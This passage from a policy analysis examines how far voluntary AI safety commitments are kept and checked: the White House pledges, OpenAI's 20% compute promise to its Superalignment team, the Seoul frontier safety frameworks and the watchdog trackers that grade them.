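They still think it fair to score companies on disclosure, because the companies made these promises in public, have spoken in favour of transparency and decide for themselves what to publish. Security concerns only partly excuse withholding information, since at least one company had published enough to pass each of the three weight-security indicators. One of the three stated aims of the commitments was also to earn the public's trust, which is hard to do without disclosure.

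This is a convincing defence of the scores as a measure of accountability. Bovens's definition requires an actor to explain its conduct, and a company that explains nothing has not done so, however well it behaves in private. The scores are much weaker evidence about conduct. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security because they gave outsiders no adequate evidence of their precautions, and the study does not show how many of them had poor security.

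Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. The researchers could confirm that a company had published a claim, but usually not that the claim was true. They also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on them.

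OpenAI passed every indicator on red-teaming. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. According to a whistleblower, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. The score and the report can both be accurate, since Wang and colleagues judged OpenAI's flagship on a later model, o1, and did not use press reports. But a reader who saw only the score would not know about the complaint.

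The two assessments conflict on bug bounties. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that OpenAI's programme excluded issues with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks here, partly because they found it had expanded the programme to include model issues. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that the promise was so loosely worded that a bounty excluding many model issues arguably complied with it.

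Stein-Perlman and Wang and colleagues both found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested for self-replication, a model's capacity to make copies of itself, which the first commitment lists among the risks to test. When Transformer asked Meta, a spokesperson replied that the company did not specifically test for self-replication but did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. Because the promise was specific, a reporter could name the missing test and the company that owed it, and the company had to explain itself. A similar exchange is unlikely over a promise to empower a safety team, which is less specific.

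Even a well-documented action may not have resulted from the promise. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company selling a product would do that anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they had changed anything because of it. The 2023 signatories did not have to publish such a report, so the study cannot show which actions the companies took because of the commitments.

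### Why the scores differ so much

Since the companies signed nearly the same text, its wording cannot explain the gap of 70 percentage points between OpenAI and Apple. Earlier signatories scored higher on average. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, while Apple, which signed last, scored lowest. The two months between the first two groups can hardly explain the difference in their averages, because both had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Apple had only about five months, which may partly explain its low score.

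Frontier Model Forum membership separates the companies even more clearly. The six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Some of this gap is automatic, because the researchers accepted membership as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators. Those indicators are worth at most 6.7 points, a fifth of the gap.

The forum's six members are the first seven signatories minus Inflection, so signing date and forum membership are almost the same variable. Only Inflection signed in the first group but stayed outside the forum. It scored like the companies that signed in September, which counts against signing date as the explanation. But Inflection is a poor test case, because Microsoft had hired away its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024.

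Company size alone explains little of the difference in scores. Apple and Nvidia are among the world's largest companies, and both scored far below Anthropic and OpenAI, which were much smaller. Large companies can afford staff to write safety reports, but evidently do not always assign staff to that work.

The best explanation is probably the kind of business each company runs. The White House wrote the commitments for frontier developers, then offered them to companies that mainly sell software, data services or chips. Wang and colleagues argue that some duties made little sense for these later signatories, such as guarding the weights of models they mostly did not develop, and recommend different commitments for different parts of the industry. The frontier developers also had more reason to publish, since campaigners and governments were already watching them. This explanation is partly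 a guess, because with only 16 companies, and with joining date, forum membership and type of business so closely linked, no statistical method could reliably separate their effects.

The wording barely differs between companies, but some commitments are clearer than others. The clearer ones did not obviously score better. The commitment on weight security names three fairly concrete measures and scored lowest. The list of risks to test is one of the most exact passages in the text, and only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all of it. At least ten companies passed the commitment on protecting children, where a partnership with a suitable charity could be enough. Because exact promises are harder to satisfy than vague ones, a low score on an exact promise may reflect more effort than a high score on a vague one.

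### The Munich election accord

In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed a narrower accord at the Munich Security Conference, against the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. Several of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had also signed the White House text. The accord's commitments applied to a company only where they were relevant to its services. This condition avoids asking a company to guard something it does not have, but it also allows a company to dismiss an inconvenient duty as irrelevant.

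Like the White House text, the accord had no official monitor. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, did part of this job by asking each signatory about its progress, and in 2025 it reported on what the companies could show. Wang and colleagues instead read what was already public. Someone who writes to a company can ask about a particular promise, follow up on a vague reply and notice when no reply comes. This is closer to what Bovens means by a forum, although a research institute cannot compel an answer or inspect a company's systems to verify it.

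The promises also vary in how easily outsiders can check them. On its public page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic links the Munich accord to several practices. One is a banner, shown in some countries, that directs people who ask its chatbot about voting to an authoritative source. Anyone in those countries can test this at election time by asking the chatbot about voting. The company also says it uses advanced monitoring to detect election-related misuse, but outsiders cannot check how well that works.

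In September 2024, the White House secured more tailored commitments against image-based sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues prefer this approach because it gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations to reflect their different platforms. The signatories of the 2023 text never received a revised version tailored in this way.

### After the change of administration

When the first companies signed, the White House said the Biden-Harris administration would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". The administration was the closest thing the commitments had to a monitor, and it left office in January 2025. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI that month, but the voluntary commitments were separate from the order and, as Wang and colleagues note, nobody revoked them. In the text of the commitments, the companies said they intended to keep them until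 regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had found that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour them. The deletion did not break any of the eight commitments, since none required a company to keep the list online, but it removed a convenient place for outsiders to find what Anthropic had promised.

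Wang and colleagues had singled out Anthropic's tracking page as a good example for other companies because it matched commitments to actions. In the version updated in July 2026, the practices are labeled with the Munich accord, the 2024 Seoul commitments and an international code of conduct, among others, but not the 2023 White House text. The missing labels do not show that the company abandoned its promise, since the page also has a separate list of commitments and still describes outside testing, bug bounties and reports on new models. But readers who want to check the 2023 commitments have to work out for themselves which practice corresponds to which promise.

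It is also unclear when the commitments end. Since December 2025, Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. A company could argue that this law covers substantially the same issues as some of the eight commitments and so releases the company from them. A critic could reply that the signatories did not have one state's law in mind, or that the law leaves out watermarks and bug bounties. The 2023 text does not designate anyone to settle the dispute.

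## OpenAI's 2023 promise of a fifth of its computing power

On July 5, 2023, sixteen days before it joined the White House commitments, OpenAI promised on its own to put a fifth of its computing power, or "compute", into research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. If naming one company is enough to produce accountability, this promise should have been easy to enforce.

To keep the promise, OpenAI would also have to divert chips from training its next model and serving customers to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what humans intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead a new team, Superalignment, which was meant to solve the core technical problems within four years.

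### The wording

OpenAI makes the promise twice in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). After introducing the new team, it writes that it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later repeats the 20% figure, adds "over the next four years" and says the compute is for aligning superintelligence, a problem it expects many teams to contribute to.

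"Secured to date" means that OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but the announcement doesn't give the amount. When Wiblin asked about this in an interview for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike said the total included everything OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had ordered. In his introduction to the episode, Wiblin left out the date and described OpenAI as giving "over 20% of their computational resources" to the project.

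It was also unclear what spending would count. In another interview that month, Leike said the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence" (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). He told Wiblin more explicitly that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team might use much of it to scale up a method that Superalignment had developed. This helps OpenAI's later defence, because Leike said it within weeks of the announcement, long before anyone complained.

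The announcement has no yearly amounts, and it gives nobody the job of reporting what OpenAI spent.

### What 20% could mean

As an invented example, suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and that the company's total capacity then doubled every year. The first reading below is how someone who missed the words "secured to date" would understand the promise. One person interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never learned which of the last three readings was right.

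| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of one year's 2023 capacity, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Even without the first reading, the total varies by a factor of four and the first year's amount by a factor of ten. The company in the example has 800 units by the fourth year, so 20 units are only 2.5% of its computing power and 5 units are about 0.6%. The amounts also depend on which chips are counted in the base. If 60 of the original 100 units were still on order, and an accountant counted only the chips already running, every number in the last three rows would fall by 60%.

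The reading in the last row makes it hardest to hold OpenAI to its promise. Under that reading, a company is on schedule whether it spends 2 units in the first year or in the third. The four years end in July 2027, so as of December 2026 OpenAI could still argue that it is not late.

### What the team received

In Kahn's investigation for Fortune, published on May 21, 2024, half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but according to these sources, senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved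 in the decisions.

Leike had resigned a few days earlier and complained publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to OODA Loop's summary of another press report that month, a team member said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may also have spoken to the other reporter, so the two reports are not necessarily independent. The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, with Sutskever's vote, and then had to take Altman back. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the start. All of them agreed that the team received far less than the promised 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

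Sutskever did not return to work after the failed attempt to fire Sam Altman. According to Kahn's sources, the team lost its only member with enough standing inside OpenAI to win arguments over compute. Their account suggests that the promise had depended on his influence with colleagues, because no one outside the company could insist on it.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. The company then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would merge the team into its broader research. The Superalignment team had lasted about ten months. It had published experiments in using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

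A more specific figure came out in 2026, when Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker finding that the team had received only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the 2023 base, it is well below the 5 units a year in the third row of the table. It fits the last row, in which nearly all the compute is used at the end. But a company that planned to use most of the compute in the fourth year would have had little reason to close its main team for the work in the first. The more natural explanation is that OpenAI had no schedule and gave the compute to other things.

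It is therefore fairly well established that the team never got a fifth of the computing power. Proving that OpenAI as a whole broke its promise is harder, because other teams could also have done work that counted toward it.

### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI still planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They asked what steps it was taking if it did, and what percentage it was actually devoting to that research if it did not.

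The senators had unintentionally broadened the promise by leaving out "secured to date" and replacing the alignment of superintelligence with AI safety in general. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to put 20% of its computing resources into safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so that request no longer applied.

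Kwon's letter also said that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. Altman made the same point in an August 1 post, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. The post begins "as we said last july" and commits at least 20% of computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

OpenAI was right that the compute was never reserved for the Superalignment team alone. But the rest of its account is hard to reconcile with its July 2023 announcement, which described the team's work as additional to "existing work at OpenAI aimed at improving the safety of current models". If that work also counts towards the 20%, OpenAI can meet much of its promise with spending it would have needed anyway to keep ChatGPT usable.

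The difference between the 2023 and 2024 wordings could be large. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The match with the promised fifth is a coincidence. Monitoring the systems a company already runs is different from researching how to align a superintelligence, so the 2023 wording would not naturally include it, but Altman's 2024 wording probably would. On that reading, a single monitoring programme could account for much or all of the promise without any new research on superintelligence.

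### Who could check

OpenAI made the promise alone, so unlike a company in a collective commitment, it could not blame a rival or "the industry" when the team got less computing power than promised. Reporters and senators knew which company to ask, and Kahn could name the executives involved in the refusals.

Checking the spending would have required the company's internal records of which projects used which chips, and the promise gave no outsider access to them. Journalists had to rely on people willing to leak. The senators could ask questions, but a letter from individual senators does not compel a company to release its records. An auditor could have settled the matter fairly quickly with the allocation records, a list of the projects that counted, and a stated number of chips from which to calculate the fifth.

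Later scrutiny had similar limits. Two nonprofit watchdogs compiled the "OpenAI Files", a report on the company's leadership and safety culture, from legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts (Fortune, 2025). Like journalists, the watchdogs could collect complaints but had no power to inspect how OpenAI used its chips.

A court can obtain internal documents and question executives under oath. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial in 2026, and some of the testimony was related to the computing promise. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified about OpenAI's decisions to dissolve its safety teams. Campbell put the end of Superalignment in late 2024, which conflicts with reports published that May. Those reports are more reliable on the date because they were written as it happened.

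Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its origins as a nonprofit, so the jury did not have to decide whether the company had kept its promise of computing power. The judge also told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," the judge said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

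### Whether reputation did any work

Because the promise had no auditor and no penalty, only damage to its reputation could discipline OpenAI. Investors did not seem put off. Around the time of Kwon's reply, the company was raising money at a valuation of $150 billion, 74% higher than earlier in the year, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers' concerns*. By the end of the Musk trial, its valuation was $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have been worth even more if it had kept its word, but any loss was too small to see against the growth of its business.

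The loss of staff is easier to see. By August 2024, nearly half of the employees who worked on long-term risks had left, according to the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Little of this can have come from bad publicity over the 20% promise, since Leike resigned before Kahn's article appeared. The shortage of compute itself helped drive people out. Their departure was a poor deterrent against breaking the promise, because the researchers who left were the ones who would have used the compute and pressed for more.

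Weeks after dissolving the team, OpenAI responded to the criticism by announcing a new safety committee that Altman would lead (Morris, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, 2024). Altman left the committee that September (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, 2024). A committee may improve decisions about safety, but creating one does not provide any of the promised compute.

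In the same weeks, public pressure led OpenAI to change its position on exit agreements. Vox had revealed that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, if they criticised the company. Altman said this was embarrassing and promised to change the paperwork. Kwon's letter then pledged not to enforce the non-disparagement terms, with some exceptions. On compute, public pressure produced only a looser restatement of the promise.

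One likely reason is that former employees had their agreements and could tell whether the company had released them from those agreements, but they had no similar way to check its use of chips. Cost probably mattered too, since changing a contract costs far less than giving up a fifth of one's computing power. In the earlier example of six companies, a small chance of detection was enough to keep a named company honest because it had so little to gain by cheating. When a company has more to gain, keeping it honest takes a higher chance of detection. OpenAI's exit agreements lowered that chance, because the people who knew how much compute the team had received stood to lose their shares by talking about it.

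## The 2024 Seoul commitments: a shared text with a deadline for each company

On May 21, 2024, OpenAI and 15 other organisations each promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. Outsiders could check this promise far more easily than OpenAI's computing promise, the subject of a Fortune investigation published the same day.

The British and South Korean governments, which hosted an AI summit in Seoul, announced the promise as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the first signatories had also signed the White House text: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China (now Z.ai) and Elon Musk's company xAI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai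 joined on February 7, 2025, MLex (2025) reported, which left them three days to meet the deadline.

### What each company owed

The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Companies are to manage severe risks, hold themselves accountable by assigning people and resources to the work, and be open with outsiders, including governments.

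Most of the detail concerns the first outcome. Each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk from a model. It tests how close its models are to those thresholds, plans safeguards to keep the risk below them, and decides in advance what to do if a model reaches one. The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds.

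METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper quotes an Anthropic threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. If a model reached that threshold and Anthropic could not stop people from getting that help, Anthropic would have to withhold the model and stop developing it under the Seoul text.

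The companies choose their own thresholds, consulting their home governments "as appropriate", so a company can make the promise easy to keep by setting its thresholds very high. Governments meant to narrow this freedom. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the European Union said in Seoul that they aimed to develop shared thresholds before the French summit. At the end of 2025, the companies' frameworks still relied on thresholds that each company had written for itself.

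The commitment to publish is a parallel one, although the drafters never wrote that "each" company must publish. The signatories promised to assess "their" models and to consult their "respective home governments", and one company's framework cannot cover another company's models. Each company's duty also doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

But each company wrote its own framework, so it could add conditions that the shared text lacked. Google had made an unconditional promise in Seoul, but in the February 2025 framework that partly fulfilled it, Google warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta promised in its framework to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

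### Who published

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* index is the fullest public record. In December 2025 it listed 12 signatories that had published a framework, six that had not published anything, and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published something other than a framework. The table combines the index with METR's comparison of the frameworks, also from December 2025. An asterisk marks the companies that joined in February 2025.

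| Signatory | Published by December 2025 | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Framework | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic* | Framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | Framework | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia* | Framework | No | No | Yes |
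| Cohere | Framework | No | No | No |
| IBM | Summary of existing AI governance | – | – | – |
| Samsung | Safety framework for AI on devices | – | – | – |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Nothing | – | – | – |
| 01.ai*, MiniMax* | Nothing | – | – | – |

Ten of the original 16 signatories and two of the four that joined later had published a framework. Anthropic had little left to do when it signed, since it had first published its policy in September 2023. Meta published its framework in the days before the summit. xAI is the clearest case of a late framework, since it published only a draft that February and finished it in August.

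The deadline seems to have had some effect. METR's original comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and in March 2025 METR counted 12, including xAI's draft. Some of those companies may have planned to publish anyway. The count was still 12 in December, so the companies that missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up.

IBM and Samsung signed a text requiring every signatory to publish a framework on severe risks. They could argue that the commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that a company with no such model has nothing to measure against a threshold. This defence is less convincing because the requirement applied to every signatory. A one-page framework explaining that the company had no frontier models, and what it would do before building one, would have been enough to start with.

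A later check covers only some of the signatories. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine leading AI companies, seven of which signed in Seoul. It found that as of June 3, almost 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework. By then, Mistral had also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

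### What publication leaves out

Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework, but only six had one with capability thresholds and both kinds of halting condition, all of which the Seoul text calls for. Six is therefore closer than twelve to the number that published what they had promised. The twelve include both Anthropic and Cohere, although METR found neither thresholds nor halting conditions in Cohere's document, which covers harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

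Even the six may fall short, since METR recorded only whether a framework contained an element, not how good it was. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its 2026 recommendations, the Future of Life Institute still urges OpenAI, Google and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework, arguing that they offer flexibility while the science of assessing these risks is young. That is a fair point about the science, but flexible thresholds also make it harder for an outsider to show that a company's model has crossed one.

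A numerical threshold does not by itself bind a company. METR noted that xAI relied on quantitative benchmarks more heavily than most companies, but the Future of Life Institute judged xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about deployment.

There is even less evidence about companies' conduct. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had fully implemented most of the policies and safeguards in their frameworks, while the index lists implementation at OpenAI, Google and xAI as in progress. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

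It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's main AI division) and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic, for example, recast some of its duties as recommendations for the industry in February 2026. These changes look like a retreat from the Seoul promise, which did not depend on competitors' actions.

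Whether it breaks that promise is less clear, because a sentence near the top of the Seoul text allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if they explain the changes publicly. The promise not to develop or deploy an unsafe model is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading a company may revise even that promise if it publishes its reasons. The governments that celebrated the commitment in Seoul probably didn't understand it this way.

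A count of published frameworks would also miss such changes, because it would treat every version of a policy the same. METR's *Published company policies*, a later version of the index, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4.

### How the trackers reach different verdicts

METR catalogues frameworks without ranking them and warns that listing a document is not an endorsement. The Midas Project, the watchdog that noticed Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments, graded the companies. Its Seoul tracker compares each original signatory's policy with the components of the promise. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every component. Anthropic had the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The announcement did not list the six, but they were probably the six original signatories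 for which METR still listed no severe-risk framework in December.

"Twelve published" and "ten fell short" can both be true because a company could publish a framework that lacked some of the components the Midas Project checked for. METR found all three of the elements in the table in Meta's published framework, but the Midas Project counted Meta among the ten because it was checking for every component. METR also included xAI in its March count on the basis of a draft that did not satisfy the Midas Project.

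The Future of Life Institute grades companies by expert judgement. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sent nine companies a 35-question survey, which five returned. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

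Among the companies without a framework, Z.ai and Mistral had promised one, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a D-, and Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F. Each pair also tied on information sharing, the area that includes compliance with the commitments. With so many indicators, these ties could be a coincidence, but breaking their promises did not visibly lower Z.ai's or Mistral's grades.

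Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalised open-source efforts like its own, since customers who download its models can add the safety controls they need. That objection may be a reason to regrade parts of the index, but it doesn't explain why Mistral could not publish a framework, because Meta and others had written one while releasing models that anyone could download.

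### xAI's draft

xAI's framework raised a question that the Seoul text leaves open, which is whether a draft counts. The company released an eight-page draft in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. The copy that METR cited in March has a file date of February 20, ten days after the deadline, so even the timing is slightly uncertain. xAI could argue that it had published something on severe risks and that the commitments expected approaches to evolve. The obvious objection is that a company can change or abandon a draft without breaking any policy, so a draft does not yet bind it to anything.

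xAI then set its own deadline of May 10 for a final version and missed it, as the Midas Project noticed and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. This failure required no interpretation. One company had promised one document by one date, and the document was not there.

In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI had not agreed to the White House commitments, which critics of other companies usually cited, but had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities. Without the Seoul text, reporters could still have called the missing report bad practice, but it would have been harder to call it a broken promise.

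The finished framework is dated August 20, 2025, 102 days after xAI's deadline and more than six months after the Paris deadline. It was still tentative, with an opening section that describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" to manage risk (xAI, 2025). In a revised framework of December 30, xAI states that it complies with California's new law on frontier AI.

The Midas Project could document the delay but not penalise it. It is hard to tell whether its criticism, the Seoul promise or the approaching law did most to get the framework finished. METR lists xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found nothing in the framework that tied a breached threshold to a deployment decision. They differ probably because xAI described circumstances in which it might hold back a model without creating a process that would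 make it do so.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had published its framework on time, so the dispute over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was about whether it had been open enough about that release. Google made the model free for anyone to use on March 25, 2025, without providing information about safety testing. On April 2, it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, says that Google's head of product for Gemini gave a different explanation a day later, which was that the company considered the release "experimental".

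*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) then drew wider attention to the gap. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release, and a longer report appeared in late June.

On August 29, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter from UK parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The letter had 60 signatories according to press reports and 63 according to its web page, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The signatories accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" for releasing Gemini 2.5 without the openness it had promised in Seoul. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

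The complaint has three parts, and Google's defence is better on some than on others.

The wording of the commitments favours Google on the late report. Signatories promised to report publicly on what their models can do and to be transparent about how they carry out the commitments, but no paragraph requires a report on the day of release. Critics can reasonably answer that people need safety information when they start using a model, not weeks later. That is a good argument about the purpose of the promise, but the companies never agreed to that deadline.

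The parliamentarians also objected to the lack of detail about outside testing. Google told TIME that it had given the model to the UK institute only after the March 25 release. Paragraph I requires a company to assess a model before deploying it, but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Its examples include evaluations by a company's home government, defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Google's headquarters are in California, even though DeepMind's are in London, so the text gave the British institute no particular claim to test the model first.

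The strongest complaint concerns paragraph VIII, under which companies explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about the UK institute's role. By August it had confirmed the institute's involvement to TIME and named three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The promise has no deadline, so a late explanation doesn't break it, but a five-month delay is hard to defend when the answer was a short list of names.

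In their letter, the parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timeline for its safety reports, and to state who tested each model and when. The shared text lacks most of these terms, so they were in effect asking Google to turn a vague commitment it had made alongside other companies into a precise one of its own.

### A standard for critics to use

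Critics of Google could also cite the White House commitments and a 2023 code of conduct. The Seoul text mattered more for the seven original signatories that had not signed the White House commitments, as the argument over Grok 4 showed. It also gave British politicians a reason to question an American company about a promise the British government had helped to arrange. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise, so critics could fault their safety practices but could not accuse them of breaking a Seoul commitment.

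Companies could still use the definition of a frontier model to avoid the commitments. Nolan reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model, as OpenAI's reasoning models outperformed it. The Seoul commitments also apply only to frontier models, so the same reasoning could exempt any model less capable than its developer's best, however many people use it.

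Even with a shared standard, critics did not focus on the companies that fell furthest short. Mistral had published no framework, whereas Google had published a framework, a model card and eventually a longer report. Yet more than 60 parliamentarians signed a letter to Google. Google was better known, DeepMind was based in London, and PauseAI's volunteers had asked their own representatives to sign it. A parallel commitment lets outsiders identify every company that falls short, but they still have to care enough about each one to complain.

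### Nobody's job to check

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, claimed that the commitments would "ensure" that companies provided transparency and accountability. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. According to the magazine's article *AI Seoul Summit*, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Four developers had agreed at the previous summit, in 2023, to let the UK institute test models before release, but Politico had already reported that three of them had yet to do so. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul promise but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

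The Seoul text appointed no monitor. Companies were to share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, which divided oversight among several countries. Britain published the list of signatories but was home to none of the 20 companies, and South Korea was home to only two. The online record of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows one update since publication, which added the four new companies three days before the Paris summit.

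In July 2025, a British parliamentarian asked the government for its assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the UK institute was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers. The minister also welcomed Google's latest framework but did not say whether Google had complied. Officials may have pressed the company harder in private. In public, nonprofits did the checking, and they could read documents, send surveys and organise letters but could not make a company answer.

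At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made new voluntary commitments about sharing aggregate data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Neither subject required a framework for severe risks, so Mistral and the other companies that had missed the Paris deadline were not given a new deadline. In its index that July, the Future of Life Institute still graded companies on the Seoul commitments and had no indicator for those made in New Delhi.

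## Open letters and joint declarations

Open letters usually require nothing of the people who sign them. They ask others to act, often a government or "AI labs" in general, so there may be no promise to hold anyone to later. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, required each company to publish a framework by a fixed date.

Some joint texts contain a collective commitment. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes one from the Asilomar AI Principles, which leading figures in AI research and industry agreed on at a 2017 conference: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Because cooperation takes at least two teams, any team can say it was willing and the others were not.

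### The pause letter and the extinction statement

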